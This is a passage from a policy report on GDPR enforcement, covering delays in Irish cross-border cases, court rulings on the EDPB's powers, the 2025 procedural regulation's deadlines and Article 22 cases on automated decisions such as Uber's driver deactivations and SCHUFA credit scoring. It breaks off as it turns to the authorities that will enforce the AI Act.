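These complaints come close to a natural experiment, because the same organisation filed them on the same day with much the same argument, but the French case was narrower. The CNIL could check a phone's set-up screens online, and it did not have to settle the general question of when advertising can be part of a contract. Some of its speed also came from not needing other authorities to agree, which is difficult to reproduce in a system designed to give one answer for all of Europe.

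### Where the years went

Several Irish cases took longer than the one about Meta's contract. Meta reported a data breach in September 2018, and the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* dates the resulting decisions to December 2024. The DPC opened an inquiry into Tinder in January 2020, according to the EDPB's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million*. That inquiry, about whether a download tool gave users a complete copy of their data, lasted nearly seven years. The EDPB's page dates the final decision to 13 November 2026, while The Irish Times gives 13 October.

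| Case | Deciding authority | Start | Final decision | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Android set-up | France | May 2018 | January 2019 | 8 months |
| WhatsApp, privacy information | Ireland | December 2018 | September 2021 | 2 years 9 months |
| Meta, contract ground | Ireland | May 2018 | December 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| Meta, data breach | Ireland | September 2018 | December 2024 | 6 years 3 months |
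| Google, location data | Ireland | February 2020 | September 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| Tinder, access to data | Ireland | January 2020 | Autumn 2026 | nearly 7 years |

The table covers prominent cases, so it does not show how long a typical cross-border complaint takes. But it suggests that disputes between authorities were not the main cause of delay. About 40 of the 55 months in the case about Meta's contract passed before the DPC circulated a draft, as did 24 of the 33 months in the WhatsApp case. The data breach case ended in 2024 after more than six years, and the Board adopted no binding decisions that year.

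Most of the time went into investigating and drafting, for which the GDPR set no deadline. These stages took so long in Ireland partly because so many large companies are based there. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, found that 87% of cross-border complaints to the DPC concerned the same eight companies, according to The Irish Times. Luxembourg had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its authority, which leads on Amazon, took a little over three years to decide a complaint that La Quadrature du Net filed in May 2018. A backlog at a single authority can thus delay enforcement for the whole continent, a problem that the AI Act may avoid because most high-risk systems will have no lead authority.

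Still, concentration could have saved time. With eight companies and a few recurring practices, an authority should be able to decide a question once and apply the answer to hundreds of complaints. To do that, it has to decide the general questions early, and the DPC decided them late.

Staff shortages must have contributed, especially in the first years, when the authorities were learning a new law and complaints all arrived at once. They explain the later cases less well, because the Google and Tinder inquiries lasted until autumn 2026 even though the DPC's budget had grown.

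National procedures also differ. The GDPR requires authorities to cooperate, but national law largely determines when a company may respond to the allegations, what a complainant may see and whether the parties can settle. *GDPR Procedural Regulation*, by the law firm Matheson, lists inconsistent national standards and delay among the main criticisms of the one-stop-shop. These differences can make an authority more cautious, since a step that is routine under its own law may give a company grounds for appeal if the case later passes through another country's procedure. Nobody seems to have measured how much time this added.

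By the ICCL's count, the DPC closed 83% of its cross-border complaints through "amicable resolution", which Irish law encourages. A settlement produces no draft decision for other authorities to object to, and it usually sets no precedent for later complaints. The DPC's preference for settlement therefore helps to explain why there were few decisions on general questions, but not why individual inquiries were slow.

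Court cases mostly cause delays after a regulator's decision. The Star's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026) reported that companies had challenged all but two of the DPC's completed investigations into large technology firms, which is why it has collected so little in fines. The prospect of an appeal probably slows investigations too, because a regulator that expects to defend its decision in court will write it more carefully. But the CNIL had the same reason for caution in 2018, and Google did appeal.

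The most convincing explanation is that one authority had a long queue, general questions were left open, and no deadline forced it to produce a draft decision. Limited resources and national law made this worse. The French case suggests that a determined authority could act much faster, at least when the facts were simple and it did not need anyone's agreement.

### The Irish regulator and its critics

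The ICCL called Ireland "the bottleneck of enforcement" in its 2023 report. It reported that the Board had overruled 75% of the DPC's decisions in cross-border investigations over five years, each time to demand tougher action. The Board had overruled only one other country in this way, and only once.

The 75% figure is based on very few cases. By January 2023 the Board had ruled on six Irish disputes, so 75% would fit six decisions out of eight. According to the same press report, the share rises to 88% if the three decisions of January 2023 are left out. Those three appear to be the Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp decisions, all of which the Board had partly overruled, so leaving them out should lower the share, not raise it. The 75% figure is safer to use, but only to describe large contested inquiries. It does not mean that other authorities rejected three quarters of everything the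 DPC did.

The decisions counted as "overruled" also differ in how far the Board disagreed with the DPC. In the WhatsApp case on privacy information, the DPC had found a breach and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. The Board found further breaches and required a higher fine, which became €225 million. In the contract cases, the Board rejected the DPC's central legal conclusion.

The DPC responded to this criticism with arguments about the law and its own independence. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the DPC still thought advertising could be part of a contract, but accepted the Board's ruling and put it into the final decisions. The DPC refused the Board's second instruction, which was to investigate whether Meta and WhatsApp used sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, and to submit new draft decisions on the results. In a statement of 19 January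 2023, the DPC replied that the Board "does not have a general supervision role akin to national courts", as quoted in IAPP's *Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC*.

There was a serious argument against letting other authorities order the lead authority to open investigations. The GDPR requires each authority to act with complete independence, and such orders reduce an authority's control over its priorities and budget. But a complainant in Vienna cannot choose another regulator. If the lead authority could exclude an issue by not investigating it, the other authorities would have nothing to object to, and the Board could settle disputes only about questions the lead authority had chosen to investigate.

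The DPC can also point out that it has imposed most of Europe's largest GDPR fines. This is good evidence against the claim that it does nothing, but weaker evidence that the DPC itself is severe, because the Board insisted on higher amounts in several of those cases.

### Rulings on the Board's powers

The DPC took the Board to the EU's General Court in early 2023. RTÉ reported that the DPC brought three actions, one each concerning Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and argued in each that the Board had exceeded its powers by ordering a new investigation into matters not yet examined.

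The DPC lost all three cases on 29 January 2025. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC’s challenge to EDPB powers dismissed*, the court had "no doubt" that the Board could give such an order, but said it may do so only when it has clearly identified a shortcoming in the lead authority's analysis. The court also ordered the DPC to pay the Board's legal costs, according to The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog’s case against EU data board* (2025). The Board lists the cases as closed and mentions no appeal.

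The Board can therefore correct investigations that are too narrow as well as decisions that are too lenient. But the ruling came six years and eight months after the complaints, and the court was still deciding whether anyone had to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data.

A year later, the Court of Justice of the European Union gave companies a new way to challenge the Board's decisions. WhatsApp had challenged the Board's 2021 decision directly, but the General Court rejected the case in December 2022. It regarded the decision as an intermediate step addressed to the DPC, and told WhatsApp to challenge the final Irish decision in an Irish court. The Court of Justice disagreed on 10 February 2026. According to its press release, *GDPR* (2026), the Board's decision affected WhatsApp directly because it settled the disputed questions for good and left the DPC no discretion.

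The ruling sent the case back to the General Court, which must still decide whether WhatsApp broke the law, more than seven years after the DPC opened its inquiry. Meta and TikTok had similar actions pending against other Board decisions.

The ruling will probably increase litigation in the short run, since a company can now challenge the Board's decision in the EU courts and the resulting fine in a national court. National courts may well wait for the EU courts to rule before they decide. In the long run the ruling could save time, because one EU court judgment would settle a disputed point for every authority, while an Irish judgment binds only the Irish authority.

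Complainants have also gained a stronger claim to see the case file, at least for now. When a complainant in the Facebook case asked to see it, the Board refused, saying its decision had not harmed her. The General Court ruled in July 2025 that the right to see the file does not depend on harm, but the Commission has appealed.

### Two readings of 2025

One-stop-shop procedures rose by about a third in 2025. Authorities registered 414 cross-border cases and started 1,299 procedures that year, according to the EDPB, compared with 350 cases and 982 procedures in 2024, according to Mondaq. The EDPB counts final decisions as procedures, and 572 of the 1,299 were final decisions. Many of these will have concluded cases from earlier years, so the resulting 44% is not the share of cases that authorities completed.

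For the second year in a row, the Board did not have to settle any disputes by binding decision. It takes this as a sign of "progress in building consensus and cooperation". Some evidence supports that view. No other authority objected to the DPC's draft decision behind the €530 million fine on TikTok, though a case of that size would very likely have gone to the Board a few years earlier. The Board had also resolved, in earlier decisions, several of the questions on which authorities used to disagree.

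A less favourable reading is that disputes disappeared because fewer contentious drafts reached the other authorities. Authorities cannot object until they receive a draft, and in 2025 the Google location and Tinder inquiries were both in their sixth year. Many of the 572 decisions may also concern settlements or minor breaches that nobody would dispute. In the ICCL's earlier count, which ran to late 2022, 64% of 159 enforcement measures in EU-wide cases were reprimands.

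The two readings are compatible. Authorities seem to agree more than they did in 2021, and the TikTok case suggests that this is not simply because drafts have become more lenient. But a year without disputes does not show how long complainants waited for a draft. The EDPB would have to publish the age of open cases, as well as the number of closed ones, to show that.

### New deadlines from April 2027

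EU lawmakers accepted that the procedure needed repair. The Commission proposed new rules in July 2023, and in November 2025 the European Parliament and Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which adds procedural rules for enforcing the GDPR in cross-border cases only. Its most important change is to set a deadline for the stage that previously had none.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Local authority passes the complaint to the presumed lead authority | 6 weeks |
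| Lead authority confirms that it is competent, or refers the question to the Board | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months after confirmation |
| Lead authority sends a draft decision | 15 months after confirmation; one extension of up to 12 months for complex cases |
| Draft decision in the simple procedure | 12 months after confirmation; up to 2 more if national law requires extra proceedings |

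Pingen (2026), in *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*, writes that investigations should conclude within 15 months. Strictly, the limit applies to the draft decision, and any objections, Board decision or appeal come afterwards.

Under the new limits, the DPC would have had to produce a draft on the Facebook complaint by about November 2019, or by November 2020 with the full extension. It produced one in October 2021. The WhatsApp draft took 24 months, which would have met the extended limit if the time were counted from the opening of the inquiry. The new deadlines are not especially strict, but they would have changed the slowest cases a great deal.

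The early summary may prove just as useful. In it, the lead authority must set out the facts, the legal issues and the planned scope of its investigation while it can still change course. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of a case that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. Under these rules, the dispute over Meta's use of sensitive data would have arisen within months of the complaint, instead of after the draft decision was finished.

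The Regulation creates two shortcuts for simple matters. The first, the simple procedure in the table, skips the summary, but any other authority concerned can veto it within two weeks. The second, early resolution, is available only for complaints about individual rights such as access and deletion. If someone complains that a company ignored a request to see or delete their data, and the authority has evidence that the company has since complied, it can close the complaint unless the complainant objects within four weeks. Matheson points out that this differs from the Irish practice of amicable settlement, because the authority makes the finding itself instead of helping the two sides to agree. The dispute over Meta's contract would not have qualified for early resolution, since it concerned the legal ground for the processing.

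Missing a deadline has only mild consequences. A late decision remains valid, which is sensible because a company could otherwise escape a fine by dragging out the case. When a complainant sues an authority for inaction, the court must take the missed deadline into account. If the lead authority extends the deadline and then misses the extended one, another authority that had warned of a need to act can also take provisional measures on its own territory. This rule does not apply if the lead authority lets the first 15 months pass without formally extending the deadline, which looks like a gap.

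The European Parliament's negotiating position, summarised in its *Further specifying procedural rules*, went further than the adopted text. It would have let people go to court against a lead authority that missed its deadlines, and would have given the Board a say at earlier stages. The digital rights network EDRi welcomes the deadlines and the rule that every complaint must end in a decision, but its *A missed opportunity for enforcement* concludes that the text "falls short of what is needed". That paper gives the ordinary deadline as 12 months, while the adopted text sets 15. Without a real sanction for missed deadlines, much will depend on whether authorities treat the limits as binding and whether national courts are willing to enforce them.

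The Regulation has been in force since 1 January 2026 but applies only to complaints lodged and investigations opened after 2 April 2027. Older cases stay under the old rules until they close. If someone complains on 3 April 2027 and the authorities use all the time they have, the draft decision will be due in late September 2028 in an ordinary case and as late as September 2029 in a complex one.

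## How have the GDPR's rules on automated decisions been enforced?

The GDPR's closest equivalent to the AI Act's human oversight duty is Article 22, which limits the decisions that a computer may take alone. In March 2021, an Amsterdam court ordered a company to explain an automated decision. EU Law Analysis (2021) said at the time that its contributors and many other scholars had expected the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions to go unused, since organisations and courts had made little use of the 1995 rules that preceded them. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million under Article 22. There were few cases in between, and in most of them the authority or court examined whether a human took part in the decision, not how well that person did the job.

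### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In its SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) divides this into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing (which includes profiling), and its effects must be serious. The GDPR's recitals give two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. The Court treats the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has objected.

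The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision entirely to a computer if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

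Public bodies depend mainly on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Advice published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch Senate, describes automated decisions as indispensable to public bodies in practice, mainly for their efficiency. However, it states that national law must prevent unlawful intrusions on people's rights.

Human intervention can therefore come before or after the decision. If a person takes a real part beforehand, the prohibition does not apply. If one of the exceptions applies, the computer may decide first, and a human may need to look at the case only when the affected person asks. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), says in its advice on automated selection that the law does not always require meaningful human intervention before an automated decision. The AI Act's oversight duties, by contrast, apply while a high-risk system is in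 use, whether or not anyone complains.

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR also require an organisation that takes decisions covered by Article 22 to tell people that it does so, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. It must provide this information at the outset under Articles 13 and 14, and again on request under Article 15.

### The escape route

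Organisations could avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the software's decisions, because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose a lender's software rejects a loan application, and an employee clicks "confirm" on that case and two hundred others the same afternoon. If the click counts as human involvement, the decision is no longer solely automated. The lender then needs none of the three exceptions, and the applicant loses the right to contest the decision under Article 22 and possibly the right to learn how the software reached its result.

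European regulators anticipated that human involvement might be merely symbolic. The guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 require it to be meaningful and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Dutch case law. The guidelines set no minimum time per case and no expected rate of disagreement with the software, so an authority has to judge each organisation's practice on the facts.

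The AP has since proposed a stricter test. In March 2025 it opened a consultation on a draft that would require reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). This goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that reviewers be able to override the system, but it is also much harder to check, because the AP would have to know which cases called for overruling.

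### Uber's fraud team

Some of the most detailed rulings on the escape route come from cases brought by UK drivers who worked through Uber and its competitor Ola. Uber had accused several of them of fraud and deactivated their accounts. The drivers belonged to a union, the ADCU, which had the support of the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, for their data and an explanation of the decisions made about them. To get the explanation, they had to show that the decisions were solely automated.

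The drivers lost at first. Uber told the district court that its software only flagged possible fraud. It said that a specialised team then investigated, and that two of the team's employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court found "meaningful human intervention" based on this description. The drivers had not contested it, so the court did not look into how the team worked in practice.

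In April 2021 the same court reached the opposite result in another case. It held that Uber had dismissed drivers by algorithm alone and ordered it to reinstate them, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But Uber offered no defence, so this default judgment is weak evidence of how Article 22 applies to a contested review.

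The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's reviewers more closely on 4 April 2023. Uber again relied on its Kraków team, which it said had investigated every case by hand. According to WageIndicator, the court found nothing to show that this work was much more than a symbolic act. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and used the conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent. WageIndicator's page ends by saying the opposite, that all cases involved meaningful human intervention, but this appears to repeat the first ruling. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* confirms that the appeal court rejected Uber's defence.

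The two courts considered much the same procedure. The first accepted a description of it, while the second expected Uber to provide evidence that it had worked as described. Who must provide that evidence matters a great deal, because drivers have no access to the reviewers' files and could hardly prove that a team in another country had rubber-stamped the software's flags. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* treats the ruling as a guide to what genuine human involvement should include.

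The Court of Appeal largely granted the drivers' requests in three parallel cases, dismissing only one driver's claim. The cases concerned deactivations, Uber's ride allocation and pricing, and Ola's "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", according to WageIndicator. The companies had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weights at an aggregated level, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola argued that they needed to protect trade secrets, but the court held that this could not justify withholding everything.

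The court limited the drivers' victory in one respect, holding that the right to information about the logic applies only to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading because the GDPR requires the information "at least in those cases". He also points out that in 2020 the Austrian authority had ordered disclosure about a decision that was not fully automated. He worries about cases in which a human formally decides but an algorithm plays a crucial part. Article 86 of the AI Act should cover many of these cases once it takes effect for high-risk systems.

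Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). This was a small penalty for a company of Uber's size after six months without full compliance.

### The €825 million fine

A second group, of more than 170 Uber drivers, went to a regulator instead. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained on their behalf to France's data protection authority. The French authority forwarded the complaint to its Dutch counterpart, the AP, which is Uber's lead authority and began investigating in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*.

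The same complaint led to three fines. The first, €10 million in December 2023, concerned information for drivers, and the second, €290 million in 2024, concerned transfers of their data to the United States. The third, €824,990,000, concerned automated decisions. The AP issued it on 17 August 2026, about six years after the complaint. It is the second largest fine ever imposed under the GDPR, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives Articles 22 and 13 as the legal basis.

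Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud, such as an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, and suspended or permanently closed them when ratings were too low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French data protection authority, the CNIL, reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Drivers who lost access to the app also lost the income from it, so the effects were significant.

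Uber has appealed. It says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could dispute them. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That is about €6.5 million per driver, a misleading figure because the 126 covers one year and one type of decision, while the infringement lasted four years and included temporary suspensions. The AP based the fine on Uber's turnover, setting it at about 1.85% out of a maximum of 4%.

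The Dutch decision does not seem to cover permanent deactivations for fraud. Uber did have human reviewers for those, but the appeal court had found their work to be little more than symbolic. The AP may have left these cases out because it is easier to prove that nobody reviewed a decision than that someone reviewed it badly. If so, even the largest fine under Article 22 shows little about how an authority would deal with poor human oversight.

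The fine may well shrink or disappear on appeal. Uber is also contesting the 2023 and 2024 fines. According to PPC Land, close to 40% of the total value of GDPR fines had been challenged or annulled by May 2026. But as with Amazon in Luxembourg, the conduct has already stopped, according to the AP.

In a collective action in Amsterdam, the Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International argues that Uber's systems for setting pay and allocating rides also breach Article 22. The claim covers drivers in seven countries since December 2020. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, cites a preliminary estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset earned less per hour because of the system, losing an average of €7,508 a year. The estimate comes from consultants the foundation hired, and no court has tested it.

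### Scores that decide for someone else

Credit scoring raises a different problem because one company calculates the score and another decides whether to lend. A German woman, whom the Court calls OQ, failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

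OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected the complaint after almost 20 months, finding no proof that SCHUFA had broken the law. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which put the question to the CJEU.

The CJEU ruled in OQ's favour in December 2023. It held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. The agency would escape Article 22 because the lender took the final decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

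The ruling makes it much harder for a credit agency to avoid Article 22 by pointing to a human who nominally makes the decision at the lender. The CJEU considered how strongly the score determined the outcome, not what the bank's employees did with it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of this factual finding. An agency whose customers often depart from its scores could still argue that it falls outside Article 22.

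This test is based on outcomes, which are easier to observe than a reviewer's attention. If an employer's recruiters almost never interview applicants whom a CV tool ranks low, the ranking itself might count as an automated decision. But conscientious reviewers would also agree with the tool most of the time if its scores were good.

Austria's job-centre algorithm raised the same issue within a single organisation. The public employment service, AMS, planned to group jobseekers by their predicted chance of finding work, which would influence the support they received. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system, partly because it feared that counsellors would adopt the result without question. A federal court lifted the ban that December because counsellors would still make the final decision. Austria's highest administrative court overturned this ruling in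 December 2023. Citing the SCHUFA case, it held that the counsellors' formal role did not settle the matter, and sent the case back for an assessment of how far the calculation determined their decisions.

The Austrian authority acted before AMS had introduced the system nationwide, so it had no record of decisions to examine and based its concern on a forecast of how counsellors would behave. Acting early can prevent harm, but it is hard to prove that human review is nominal before anyone has carried it out.

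### Explaining a refused phone contract

The longest dispute over an explanation concerned a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer, CK, the contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically and found her creditworthiness insufficient. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court and lost in October 2019, according to the judgment published by BAILII.

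That decision was final and enforceable, but CK still did not get an explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided nothing new. The information CK had received did not fit the outcome, since it showed a very good credit rating. She went to court again, and this second court asked the CJEU for guidance. The CJEU suspended the case for 14 months because of the SCHUFA proceedings.

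In February 2025, more than five years after CK's first court victory, the CJEU confirmed a right to an explanation. The explanation must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way the person can understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed list of every step is enough. It might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

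The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets to refuse access. A company that invokes them must hand the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the CJEU held that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. The disclosure requirement gives regulators a reason to inspect the system themselves, but they need staff who can understand it.

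German authorities have imposed fines for similar refusals. In 2023 the Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000 because it would not tell a customer in useful detail why its software had rejected his credit card application. In 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company nearly €500,000 for rejecting credit card applications by algorithm, without human oversight or adequate explanations, according to Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026). Both cases were simple to prove because the authority could read the company's reply to the customer and did not have to assess how well an employee had reviewed the software's result.

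More decisions followed the CJEU's rulings. PPC Land lists an Austrian decision of September 2025 that found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful, and a German court order of November 2025 that required SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that had run automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. Article 22 is now most settled in credit scoring, presumably because refusals are common, applicants know about them, and the CJEU has answered the main legal question.

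### Cases that regulators opened themselves

In 2019, the Italian authority, the Garante, inspected two food delivery companies on its own initiative. In the summer of 2021, it fined Foodinho, a subsidiary of the Spanish company Glovo, €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million. Both companies used algorithms to manage their riders and had not told them clearly enough how these worked. The Garante also found that Foodinho had no procedure for riders to obtain human intervention or contest a decision. A Milan court annulled the Foodinho fine, but Italy's highest court set that judgment aside in September 2023.

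Foodinho's first fine evidently did not make its automated decisions lawful, and the Garante fined the company again in November 2024, this time €5 million. The Garante had opened the second investigation after the press reported that the company's system had automatically deactivated the account of a rider who had died in a road accident while working.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has tried a preventive approach with the tax service. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter to the responsible minister, the AP urgently asked the service to draw up a plan for testing its automated selection tools against Article 22. Such a request takes far fewer resources than an investigation and can cover many systems at once. But it relies on the organisation to examine itself, and the AP would still have to check the answers.

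### Who started the cases, and what they examined

| Case | Who started it | Time taken | Result | What the authority or court examined about the human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | Individual, against a regulator's refusal to act | Complaint October 2018, EU ruling December 2023 | Score can itself be an automated decision; no fine | How strongly lenders relied on the score |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | Individual | First court ruling October 2019, EU ruling February 2025 | Right to an explanation; no fine | Nothing; the dispute was about the explanation |
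| Uber and Ola, Amsterdam courts | Drivers, with their union | First rulings March 2021, appeal April 2023 | Disclosure ordered; €584,000 in penalties for Uber's delay | What Uber's reviewers did, on appeal |
| Uber, Dutch authority | Drivers, through a human rights group | Complaint 2020, fine August 2026 | €825 million; Uber has appealed | Whether a human took part |
| Foodinho and Deliveroo, Italy | Regulator | Inspections 2019, fines summer 2021 | €2.6 million and €2.5 million | Whether riders could obtain human intervention |
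| AMS, Austria | Regulator | Ban August 2020, top court December 2023 | Sent back to the lower court | How far the score determined counsellors' decisions |
| Credit cards, Berlin | Individual | Fine 2023 | €300,000 | Nothing; the dispute was about the explanation |
| Credit cards, Hamburg | Not known | Fine 2025 | Nearly €500,000 | Whether a human took part |

Only the Amsterdam appeal court examined the work of human reviewers in any detail, and it did so in a private lawsuit. It relied on what Uber had failed to show, and did not need to inspect the team's files or observe its work. No data protection authority in the table fined an organisation because its reviewers had been careless, rushed or too ready to agree with the software. Some unpublished or less prominent decisions may have imposed such fines, but the best-known ones were all based on simpler facts.

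The authorities may have had good reasons for this. When a company has no reviewer at all, or sends a customer an empty explanation, the breach is easy to prove and a court is likely to uphold the fine, so it makes sense to deal with such cases first. But these cases will become rarer as companies learn to put a person in the process, which the AI Act will require.

Individuals and organisations acting for them started most of the cases, and these were also the slowest. The two that reached the CJEU took over five years from the first complaint or ruling, and the complaint that led to the Dutch fine took about six. The Italian cases took about two years from inspection to fine. The comparison is rough because the Italian cases did not need an EU court ruling, and it does not show that authorities always work faster on their own initiative.

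Another drawback of relying on complaints is that people must know that a computer made a decision about them and that they have rights. According to PPC Land, a survey that the AP published in April 2026 found that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they can demand a human review. The drivers in Amsterdam and Paris were backed by organisations that knew the law, but a rejected job applicant usually has no such support and may not suspect that software was involved.

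### Enforcing the duty to inform

Authorities have found it easier to enforce the GDPR's transparency duties than Article 22 itself, because the main evidence is often a document. In *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) fined Uber €10 million and objected, among other things, that the company had given drivers its guidance notes only in English, which an official can check by looking at the notes. According to Financier Worldwide, the Spanish authority fined a financial institution €3 million in 2022 for unlawful commercial profiling that it had told customers too little about.

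In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board launched a coordinated action in which 25 authorities are assessing whether organisations in various sectors properly inform people about the use of their data. According to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 30 March 2026* (2026), the Board will combine the findings in a single report, which could lead to further enforcement.

Unlike the individual cases, the action could give an idea of how common breaches are among organisations that nobody has complained about. But it covers information on data use in general, so even a good result would not show that organisations explain their automated decisions well. A company can have an excellent privacy notice and still send rejected applicants a standard letter.

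The standard for explanations may soon become clearer, at least in the Netherlands. In April 2026 the AP opened a consultation on a draft about the right to an explanation, which covers how general and individual explanations differ and how far trade secrets can limit what companies must explain. A clearer standard would make it harder for companies to claim that they did not know what "meaningful information" meant.

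### The proposal to change Article 22

The law behind these cases may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would amend the GDPR and is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. PPC Land reports that the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may take automated decisions. In August 2026 PPC Land still described the text as in flux.

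The new form would change less than it seems to, because the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions. The more important change concerns decisions that are necessary for a contract. Under the proposal, an organisation could make these decisions by automated means alone, even if a human could have made them. A customer can currently argue that an automated refusal was not "necessary" because an employee could have looked at the application, but that argument would fail under the proposal.

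According to PPC Land, the analysis in the Uber case would have been different under this text. Uber could have argued that automatic suspensions were necessary for its contracts with drivers, but it would still have had to show why. The AP's separate finding that Uber did not inform drivers properly would not have depended on this argument. If lawmakers also keep the existing safeguards, drivers could demand a human review after the decision.

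The proposal would make the escape route less attractive, since a company that may lawfully let software decide has little reason to hire someone to click "confirm". It would also remove some of the pressure to involve a human before the decision. For systems covered by both laws, that pressure would have to come mainly from the AI Act. *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, 2025) summarises a chapter by Tristan Radtke, a legal scholar in Munich, who argues that the two approaches to human oversight may work well together. But he also finds that oversight is only as effective as the tools available in practice. Changing the wording of Article 22 will not provide those tools.

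## Who will enforce the AI Act's oversight rules, and are they ready?

Under the GDPR, the same kind of regulator handles automated decisions at a bank, a delivery company or a job centre. The AI Act divides this work among several kinds of authority, and each government chooses most of them for itself.

Every member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Notifying authorities approve the independent bodies that test certain systems before they go on sale. These authorities matter little for hiring tools, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that may need such a test, according to the recitals of the Omnibus. The provider of a CV-ranking tool assesses its own product, so a market surveillance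 authority may be the first public body to examine the tool, when employers are already using it.

These authorities have considerable formal powers. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists powers to access a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections, and impose penalties.

Some uses go to specialised authorities:

- Financial supervisors are responsible for high-risk systems that banks and insurers use in direct connection with their financial services, such as credit scoring. A bank's CV tool has no such connection, so it would normally go to the same authority as any other employer's.
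- For law enforcement, migration, border control, justice and elections, governments must appoint the data protection authority or a body with equivalent independence, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *EU AI Act Member States responsibilities infographic* (2024) shows. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency, notes that authorities in such fields must be "fully independent".
- For AI in products such as medical devices, the authority that already checks the product normally does the work.

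Hiring is not on this list, so a government can assign enforcement for hiring systems to a telecoms regulator, a labour inspectorate or a new AI agency. The data protection authority will still enforce the GDPR against the same employers.

### Who supervises which hiring tool

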